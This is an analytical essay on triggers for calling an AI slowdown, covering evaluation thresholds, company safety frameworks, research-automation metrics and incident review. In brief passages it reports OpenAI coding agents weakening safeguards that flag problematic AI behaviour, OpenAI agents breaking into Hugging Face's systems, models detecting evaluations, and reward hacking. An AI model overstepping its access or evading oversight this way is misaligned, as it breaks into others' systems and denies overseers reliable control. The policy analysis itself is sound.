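The two camps agree on process rules more than they seem to. Supporters of evidence-based policy also want tests before release, more disclosure, and protection for outside researchers. They also like the idea of agreeing on responses in advance, so that people who disagree about when evidence will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by researchers from around the world, similarly says that policymakers could help by establishing "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure". The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much harm an unnecessary substantive rule would do.

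Casper and colleagues may underestimate the harm process rules can do. They say that if a government makes too many companies register, the only harm is some extra paperwork. But advocates can lose credibility over a badly chosen threshold, as The Future Society did when critics treated its low limit on training as a failed forecast. Companies also fear that reporting duties will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if policymakers concluded from the reports that stricter rules were necessary.

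A pause is about as substantive as a rule can be, so an advocate who puts p at 10 percent can press for registration and incident reports now and wait for stronger evidence before demanding a halt. The reports might supply that evidence, but they would not shorten the 12-month lead time. If legislators wait for alarming reports before they discuss a slowdown, the lead time will start only then.

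## Using evaluation results as triggers

An advocate who isn't ready to demand a halt can make a conditional call by naming the test result that would justify one. This is attractive because people can later check whether a model reached that result. Frontier developers have used the same idea in their safety frameworks since 2023. In 2026 they restricted a model and some research findings in response to alarming results, but none of those results led to a general pause.

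### Turning a fear into a score

Suppose an advocate fears that AI will help an amateur make a biological weapon. Six decisions turn that fear into a trigger:

1. Name the harm. An amateur releases a pathogen that kills a great many people.
2. Find the capability it needs. The model can guide an untrained person through making and releasing the weapon.
3. Choose a test. Untrained volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, half of them with the model's help and half without.
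4. Set the score. The model raises the share of volunteers who succeed by five percentage points.
5. Leave a safety margin. The response begins earlier, when the model matches specialists on written questions about the hardest steps.
6. State what follows. The developer withholds the model until users can no longer get this help from it, and stops training stronger ones if it can't manage that.

A 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer by Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop the idea, gives a similar example. The ideal experiment would be to give amateurs the model and see whether they could make a real weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it. Laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen come closest, but they are slow and expensive, so most testers use written questions. If a model does badly on those, it is unlikely to be much help to an amateur, but it may do well and still be unable to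 guide one through the work.

The score of five points can be derived from a limit on risk, as in this example, where all the numbers are invented. Suppose a government decides that AI may add at most one percentage point to the yearly chance of such an attack, two amateurs make a serious attempt each year, and one in ten of those able to make the weapon would go on to release it. If the model raises the share of amateurs who can make the weapon by x, it adds about 2 × 0.1 × x to the yearly chance of an attack. That reaches 0.01 when x is 0.05, or five percentage points.

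If 5 percent of volunteers succeed without the model, researchers need more than 400 people in each group for a good chance of detecting a rise to 10 percent. To detect a rise to 7 percent, they would need about 2,200 in each group. So the safety margin usually has to come from an easier test rather than a lower trigger score on the same test.

The margin allows for the time needed to put a response in place. It also allows for testers underestimating a model, which may do much better with different prompts, extra training or more tools. Testers may also overestimate a model if it has memorised similar questions from its training data.

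### Limits on computing power, capability and risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compared three kinds of threshold.

| Threshold | Example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The EU's AI Act adds duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Easy to measure, and to forecast early in development | A very rough guide to danger |
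| Capability | A model can guide an amateur through making a weapon | Closer to the danger, and testable | Leaves open how much harm is likely |
| Risk | AI may add at most one percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack | States directly what people want to avoid | Estimates are highly unreliable |

They recommend using compute, risk and capability thresholds together. The compute threshold identifies models that need a closer look, and the risk threshold helps set the capability threshold, which is then the basis for most decisions. Other industries can rely on risk thresholds more directly. American aviation regulators, for example, want failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

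Nobody can estimate AI risks that precisely. If ten amateurs made an attempt each year instead of two, the permitted rise in the example would fall from five points to one. Koessler and her colleagues also warn that companies would have a reason to produce low estimates. But a risk threshold at least makes people argue about how much danger they will accept, and Koessler and her colleagues think regulators have a better claim than companies to decide this.

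### Plans to stop when a model fails a test

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a scheme in which one model's bad result would affect every developer. It has five steps:

1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
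4. Researchers analyse the capability, and the developers put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only once the developers meet set safety thresholds.

Because rivals stop as well, a developer that reports a bad result doesn't simply lose its lead to them. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a single auditor who tests all their models, or a law. Under the first three, developers would be free to withdraw, and an agreement among competitors to stop work may break antitrust law.

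Karnofsky's 2024 primer describes *if-then commitments*, in which a developer promises to have particular safeguards ready if a model gains a certain dangerous capability, and to delay its work if the safeguards aren't ready. People who think the danger will come soon can expect strong safeguards, while those who doubt it will ever come can expect the commitment to require little more than some testing.

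*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives criteria for choosing a tripwire capability. The capability should have a plausible way of causing harm, and it should be one that might emerge fairly soon. The safeguards should be hard to build, because an easy fix doesn't need an elaborate commitment. There should be at least a real chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. Fraud might fail this last criterion, because banks would probably improve their defences after the first incidents.

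The last criterion is that the description should be clear enough for testers to design a *limit eval*, the hardest test they could realistically run. For the weapon example, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through an equally difficult but safe task. A model that passed might still be harmless in practice, but no further test could show that, so Karnofsky thinks developers should assume the danger is real. He suggested six tripwires: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for hacking, and one each for persuasion and the automation of AI research.

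### How Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since followed. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's models outgrew its ability to apply the necessary safety procedures.

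The commitment always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) traces how it grew. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

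In February 2026 Anthropic removed the general commitment. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company promised to maintain its existing safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons. It turned harder measures, such as strong protection against states stealing its models, into recommendations for the whole industry. It now promises to delay its most capable models in two situations:

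- Anthropic clearly leads its rivals and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Every competitor with a similarly capable model can make such an argument, and Anthropic hasn't matched their safety measures.

In both cases the trigger depends on rivals as well as on the model. Anthropic may pause outside these two cases but does not have to, and it revised the policy in April to make this explicit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which followed in July, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

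Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, governments had acted slowly, and the political mood had turned against regulation. Second, a company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone, since the research organisation RAND had found that the highest standard of security was "currently not possible". Third, test results had been much more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

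Anthropic had hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act. After two and a half years, it concluded that its own uncertainty had made this case weak, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to base a call for a slowdown on a test score.

The company also argued, and repeated in June, that a pause could help the least careful developers. It said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

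### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, had expected some people to be upset. In his own *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on the same day as the new version, he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. But he conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

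Some of that impression came from Anthropic's staff. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in this way. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in such claims, but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen.

Yudkowsky said he had been right to call the policy empty. A reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* then asked whether anyone could find where he had said so in advance. Advocates who want credit for their predictions need to record them where other people can find them.

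Williams and Freund worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought a real pause would have credibly signaled danger and might have moved others to act. A published report that admits high risk while defending a release won't have the same effect. They argued that if Anthropic thinks companies can only solve the problem together, it should push harder for regulation.

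But Williams and Freund ended up more positive about the new policy than they began. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences for the company would be severe. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' overall risk every three to six months, including some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund would rather have an honest account of what the company will do than a promise it wouldn't keep. Their preference is reasonable, but advocates who had planned to call for a slowdown when Anthropic paused no longer have that trigger.

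### The OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks

In 2024 OpenAI's policy was worded more strictly than Google DeepMind's. OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. It could not release a model that still rated high after safeguards, or further develop one that still rated critical. Google DeepMind also listed dangerous capability levels, but decided case by case which safeguards each one required. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", so it could respond without pausing.

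Both companies revised their frameworks in 2025. OpenAI's April version kept only the high and critical levels. A model at the high level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI also said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind matched recommended security levels to particular capabilities and, in September, added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it covers. It treated pausing development as one possible response, and said its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar protocols.

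The companies differ in how firmly they promise to stop, but all three have left themselves room to respond to what rivals do. An advocate can't assume that a bad test result at one company will stop work there, let alone anywhere else. Laws in California, New York and the EU have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. This makes broken promises easier to spot, but a company can publish a framework that doesn't include a promise to pause.

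### What alarming results led to in 2026

Two discoveries in 2026 were serious enough for companies to restrict access. The first was that Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding software vulnerabilities that Anthropic kept it from the public in April. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for hacking at the time, although Karnofsky had proposed two in 2024, so the company's best-known restriction of the year did not come from one of the policy's triggers. The restriction still allowed Anthropic to use the model internally.

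*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The model found it in 60 hours, after experts had reviewed HAWK for two years and missed it. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, before anyone had deployed it.

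By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government about other cryptographic weaknesses. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the US National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

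The reported request was to pause one field of research, not AI development as a whole, and even that was controversial. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

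In both cases, the companies responded to a specific danger with a targeted restriction. They could act quickly because they controlled the model and the findings, and they gave up far less than they would have by halting training. That may well have been the right response. But these cases suggest that even a striking test result will probably lead only to a restriction on access, unless people have already agreed that it should trigger a stronger response.

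### Thresholds that move and tests that models recognise

A developer that sets its own threshold can change it when a model gets close. In 2023 Anthropic planned stronger safeguards for models able to copy themselves and adapt without human help. A year later it decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require those safeguards, only more tests and faster preparation.

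Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research at a more awkward time. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, because it could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher. But it said that ruling out this level of ability was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later it dropped that threshold and kept a higher one, which it redefined in April and again in July.

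Anthropic had already committed to publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its newer models, whether or not they crossed the threshold. Some revisions also made its thresholds easier to test. In May, it replaced a vague threshold for help with novel weapons. A model crosses the new one if it lets a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic admits that the threshold for AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize". But outsiders can't rely on a trigger that a company may change, for whatever reason, as its models approach it. Advocates can at least keep using the original wording and report when a model meets it.

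Ambiguous results cause less trouble when the response demands less of a company. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened the safeguards meant to stop its model from helping with chemical and biological weapons, even though it wasn't certain that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. A pause would demand far more, so companies would have much more reason to dispute an unclear result. Whoever sets a trigger for a pause should therefore say in advance whether an inconclusive result counts.

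Some models also suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that one recent model considered this possibility in 96 percent of cases in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, but its good behaviour is weaker evidence that it is safe. Dangerous behaviour is still informative, because a model trying to look safe would have reason to hide it.

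This is one reason to make developers show a model is safe instead of waiting for someone to prove it is dangerous. Anthropic moved partly in that direction in 2024, when it began requiring an argument that each model was well short of the company's thresholds. The developer then bears the burden of an unclear result, but this helps outsiders only if someone independent judges the argument.

### How far a dramatic result would move sceptics

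Even a clear result might persuade fewer people than an advocate expects. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics in spring 2023. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. The two groups spent eight weeks looking for developments by 2030 that would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the study defined as human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

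One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The typical sceptic gave this a 1 percent chance. The table shows each group's median estimate of the risk of catastrophe, depending on what happens by 2030.

| Development by 2030 | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if it doesn't | Worried group, if it happens | Worried group, if it doesn't |
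|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 1% | 0.1% | 25% | 23% |
| Superforecasters as a group change their view of AI risk | 1% | 0.02% | 28% | 17% |
| Governments require tests before release | 0.1% | 0.1% | 21% | 21% |

The alarming test result would raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold but leave the groups about 24 points apart. On average, the researchers expected the answer to this question to close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant.

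That figure can make sceptics look more stubborn than they are, because it includes the much likelier case where testers find nothing. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect to change their mind much. If they saw more than a 10 percent chance of soon believing it was 1 percent, their estimate should already be above 0.1 percent. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their estimates.

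The study was very small, and the researchers chose people who already disagreed strongly. The forecasts were also made before 2026, so the same sceptics might answer differently today. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* notes that most of the questions will have answers in 2030, which should show whose short-term forecasts were better.

A rise to 1 percent could still affect what sceptics are willing to support. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1 percent chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance. Under the decision rule, a 1 percent risk justifies a measure if a correct call would do more than about 100 times as much good as a false alarm would do harm. A 1 percent risk could be enough to justify compulsory testing and, for some people,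 a pause.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found that both groups would learn a lot from seeing whether people they respected had changed their minds. An advocate might therefore persuade more sceptics by asking a few of them, before the test, to say publicly which result would change their view.

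## Using the automation of AI research as a trigger

Most of the people who called for a slowdown in 2026 feared AI's ability to build better AI more than any other capability. OpenAI has suggested that the field may need to decide whether to slow down as it gets close to recursive self-improvement. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. To turn this fear into a trigger, advocates need to know how much AI research is automated and whether the automation speeds up progress.

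### Why automated research leaves less time to act

A dangerous capability that doubles every eight months grows almost threefold in the year it might take to arrange a slowdown. If automation makes research twice as fast, the capability grows eightfold in that year. By the earlier rule for lead times, the trigger would have to drop from 35 percent of the dangerous level to 12.5 percent.

People also check less of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) compares the hours that agents and people work in the company's research organisation. Before June, agents worked fewer total hours than people. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 days for every day a person worked, which is more than anyone can read closely while doing their own job.

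At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck, so Claude now reviews proposed changes before they go in. The company tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot website. This is useful because engineers had missed all of those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed the other two-thirds. More worryingly, two of OpenAI's coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

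Progress may still level off. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, but accepts that research judgment might not improve with scale, or that chips and electricity might run short. Automation can also help with safety. In April, Anthropic gave agents an open problem, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using about $18,000 of computing. Although people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, halting all automated research would also halt work like this.

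### What the companies have measured

Three leading companies have published figures on how much of their own work AI does. Anthropic's are in its June article, and OpenAI's are in a second report, *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. Google DeepMind's appeared in October in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

| Measure | Reading | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
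| Share of merged code written by Claude (Anthropic, May) | Over 80% | Whether the work gets done any sooner |
| Code merged per engineer per day (Anthropic, second quarter) | 8 times the 2024 level | Whether anybody needed the extra code |
| Two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed without help (OpenAI, October) | 46%, up from 23% in March | Changes in which tasks people hand over |
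| Code changes that a person had to steer or contribute to (Google DeepMind, October) | About 88% | Whether the person spent a minute or a day on them |

OpenAI's figures come closest to measuring what agents can do alone. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, agents' success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent between March and October. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so some of the improvement could come from people choosing more suitable tasks. Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25 percent of jobs that involved writing the code for running finished models.

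None of this shows whether AI can decide what to research, which Anthropic has tried to test. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged the answers. In November 2025, the judge preferred the suggestions of Anthropic's best model to the researcher's choices 51 percent of the time, and by April 2026 a newer model reached 64 percent. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

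Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. It said its capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed one model's unusually good score to more computing power and organisational investment. But by late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was using the term loosely, to mean AI helping to build its successors. The lab may have sped up since October, or he may have been less careful than its researchers. If an advocate quotes only one of these statements, critics are likely to quote the other.

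### Why more code is not faster progress

Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours in every 100 writing code, and the rest planning, waiting for experiments and judging results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, it takes 5 hours. The other 60 hours don't change, so the same work takes 65 hours and research goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even if the code took no time at all, research could go only 1.7 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can go.

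The share of code that AI writes is an even worse guide. If Claude takes as long to write code as an engineer would, its share could rise from zero to 100 percent without anyone finishing sooner.

The amount of code is misleading in a different way. In a discussion of a post by Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, one reader pointed out that if coding took half of an engineer's time and always had to advance in step with the other half, even instant coding could only double the engineer's output. An eightfold rise in code therefore suggests that engineers now produce far more code for each hour of other work. Anthropic agrees that the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes greatly reduced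 one class of errors, but nobody would otherwise have spent four years on them, so Anthropic's research did not move ahead by four years.

Asking staff doesn't solve the problem. METR (2026) thought that a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. OpenAI instead asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep the best coding agents, and the median answer was 30 percent. That suggests researchers value the agents highly, though they knew they wouldn't actually have to give up the computing power.

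### An outside estimate of the speed-up

The best evidence on the speed of progress itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. Anthropic's capability index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

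METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If the causes add up, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. METR was very unsure of this, and when it included models from all developers, its estimate of the overall pace fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times the old level.

Progress has also accelerated before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best scores on its public index began growing almost twice as fast in April 2024. It links that change to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. An advocate who cites faster progress as grounds for a slowdown still has to show that the automation of AI research caused it.

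Outsiders would have had trouble seeing the latest acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the thezvi blog, noted that the acceleration shows clearly only when the unreleased models are counted. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up.

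In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reported that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than twofold. A private version, which METR read, also had a central estimate just below two but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either version, so a trigger set at exactly two would lead to disputes over whether it had been reached, which nobody could settle.

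In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Both can be true, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

### Waiting periods between models

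One response to the automation of AI research is to make companies wait before they use a new model to build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait, though its staff can use the new model for safety work from the first day.

Waiting to use a new model delays research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers keep working with the older model. If the new model would let them work twice as fast, a 14-day wait loses them 7 days, since the work they do in that time would have taken 7 days with the new model. The table shows the time lost in other cases.

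| How much faster the new model makes research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 3 days lost | 14 days | 21 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

One advantage of this idea is that a wait sets a company back only a little while AI contributes little to its research, and more as AI takes over. The wait also gives people time to test a model before its work goes into its successor, and that may matter more than the delay.

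In August, OpenAI restricted its researchers' use of Astra, their best model, after early signs that it might have critical hacking capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but researchers moved enough work to other models to make up about 85 percent of the drop. A waiting period would probably redirect research in the same way.

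Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. He supposes, optimistically, that once recursive self-improvement takes off, Anthropic would need six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. The legally required waits Amodei proposes would total 12 to 18 months, which is at least long enough to negotiate something else. In Anthropic's defence, Amodei called the 14 days an experiment and said the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic's own wait may be so much shorter than the one it proposes for everyone because a company that waits alone risks losing its lead.

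### Limits based on perplexity

Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and they suggest using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a passage has three tokens, and before seeing each one the model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. The product is 1/64, and its cube root, a kind of average, is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. Better predictions give a lower perplexity, down to 1 for a perfect predictor.

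Developers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call *loss*. OpenAI measures it after pre-training but before reinforcement learning, on private code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics when their loss fell to about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

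Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a particular milestone. Perplexity has some appeal for this purpose because, as Lorica (2026) observed in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, it has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

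Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but thought using loss as a limit had three drawbacks.

It leaves out whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index:

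| Model | Loss after pre-training | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but o1 and o3 were more capable. Loss also tracked capability poorly over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time.

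Kaplan's second objection was that companies could shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gave an extreme example. A company could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would give any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

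Third, Kaplan thought a limit on pre-training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he said "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a model can learn to get a high score in ways its trainers never intended.

He also pointed out that each company tests its models on its own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the scores. Larsen and his colleagues, who work at the group behind *AI 2027*, think a neutral third party could fix this fairly easily with a shared test. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods during a slowdown and could use them all at once when it ended. They would still support the limit if an independent party enforced it, because companies could add other measures later.

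Someone would still have to choose the number. Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity, so a limit at 0.70 might come well before the danger or well after it. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A combination would be harder to game, but companies would also have more to disagree about.

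### Which reading would justify a call

Measures of activity, such as the share of code AI writes or the hours agents work, make poor triggers because they could rise to any level without research speeding up. A better trigger would be a finding by independent evaluators with access to unreleased models that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at a leading company. METR's estimate is already close to a doubling.

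On its own, such a finding shows that there is less time, not that disaster is near, so an advocate should move their other triggers earlier. In the earlier example, the trigger at 35 percent of the dangerous level should drop to 21 percent at the low end of METR's range, and to 5 percent at the high end. The finding is also enough to justify calling for measures such as a waiting period or compulsory reporting, which would do little harm if the acceleration turns out to be temporary.

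Calling for a halt needs evidence that people are losing control of the research, and there is little so far. At OpenAI people still set the priorities, and as of September they had stepped in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. One possible trigger is a higher score on Anthropic's test of research judgment, in which models beat researchers' good choices 20 percent of the time. If that rose to half, people would have lost most of the advantage they still have. A second sign would be people approving most changes without reading them, although no company publishes how often this happens.

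Waiting until AI can build its successor alone would be a mistake. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Anyone who wants a slowdown in force by then has to call for it by March 2027 if it takes 12 months to arrange, and is already late if it takes 24. Advocates who use OpenAI's target don't have to stake their own credibility on a date.

For now, outsiders see mostly what companies choose to show them. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a loss curve, but either could stop, and METR could not publish most of its best evidence. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. If the share going into making models more capable kept growing, outsiders would at least know that a company was not slowing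 down. OpenAI itself thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. An advocate can press for that requirement now, because a company could otherwise pass the trigger months before anyone outside found out.

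## Judging whether an incident justifies a call

An incident can reveal a danger before the company responsible has noticed it. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents and admitted this publicly the next day.

An AI incident can be a *warning shot*, which reveals a catastrophic danger without itself being a catastrophe, or an ordinary accident that happens to involve AI. The public tends to pay most attention in the first few days, when nobody knows much about what happened, so advocates should decide beforehand what they would need to know before calling for a slowdown.

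### Six questions for any incident

1. Did AI cause it? If nobody can show that it did, the incident is no reason for a call.
2. Did someone misuse the AI, did it malfunction in an ordinary way, or did it act against its developer's intentions? Misuse is mainly a reason to restrict access, and an ordinary malfunction is a reason to fix the product. A slowdown makes most sense when AI acts against its developer's intentions, because researchers need time to learn how to prevent that.
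3. Would the harm grow with capability? A model that gives wrong answers should do less harm as it improves, but one that breaks into other people's computers could do more.
4. Would a simple repair end the danger? If so, the advocate should ask for the repair.
5. Has anyone independent investigated? Companies have reasons to play an incident down, and campaigners have reasons to exaggerate it.
6. Has it happened at other companies? If it has, one company's carelessness is a less likely explanation.

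The list leaves out how much damage the incident did. Damage affects how many people will listen to a call, but even a nearly harmless incident can reveal a serious danger, and we may learn nothing new from a very damaging one.

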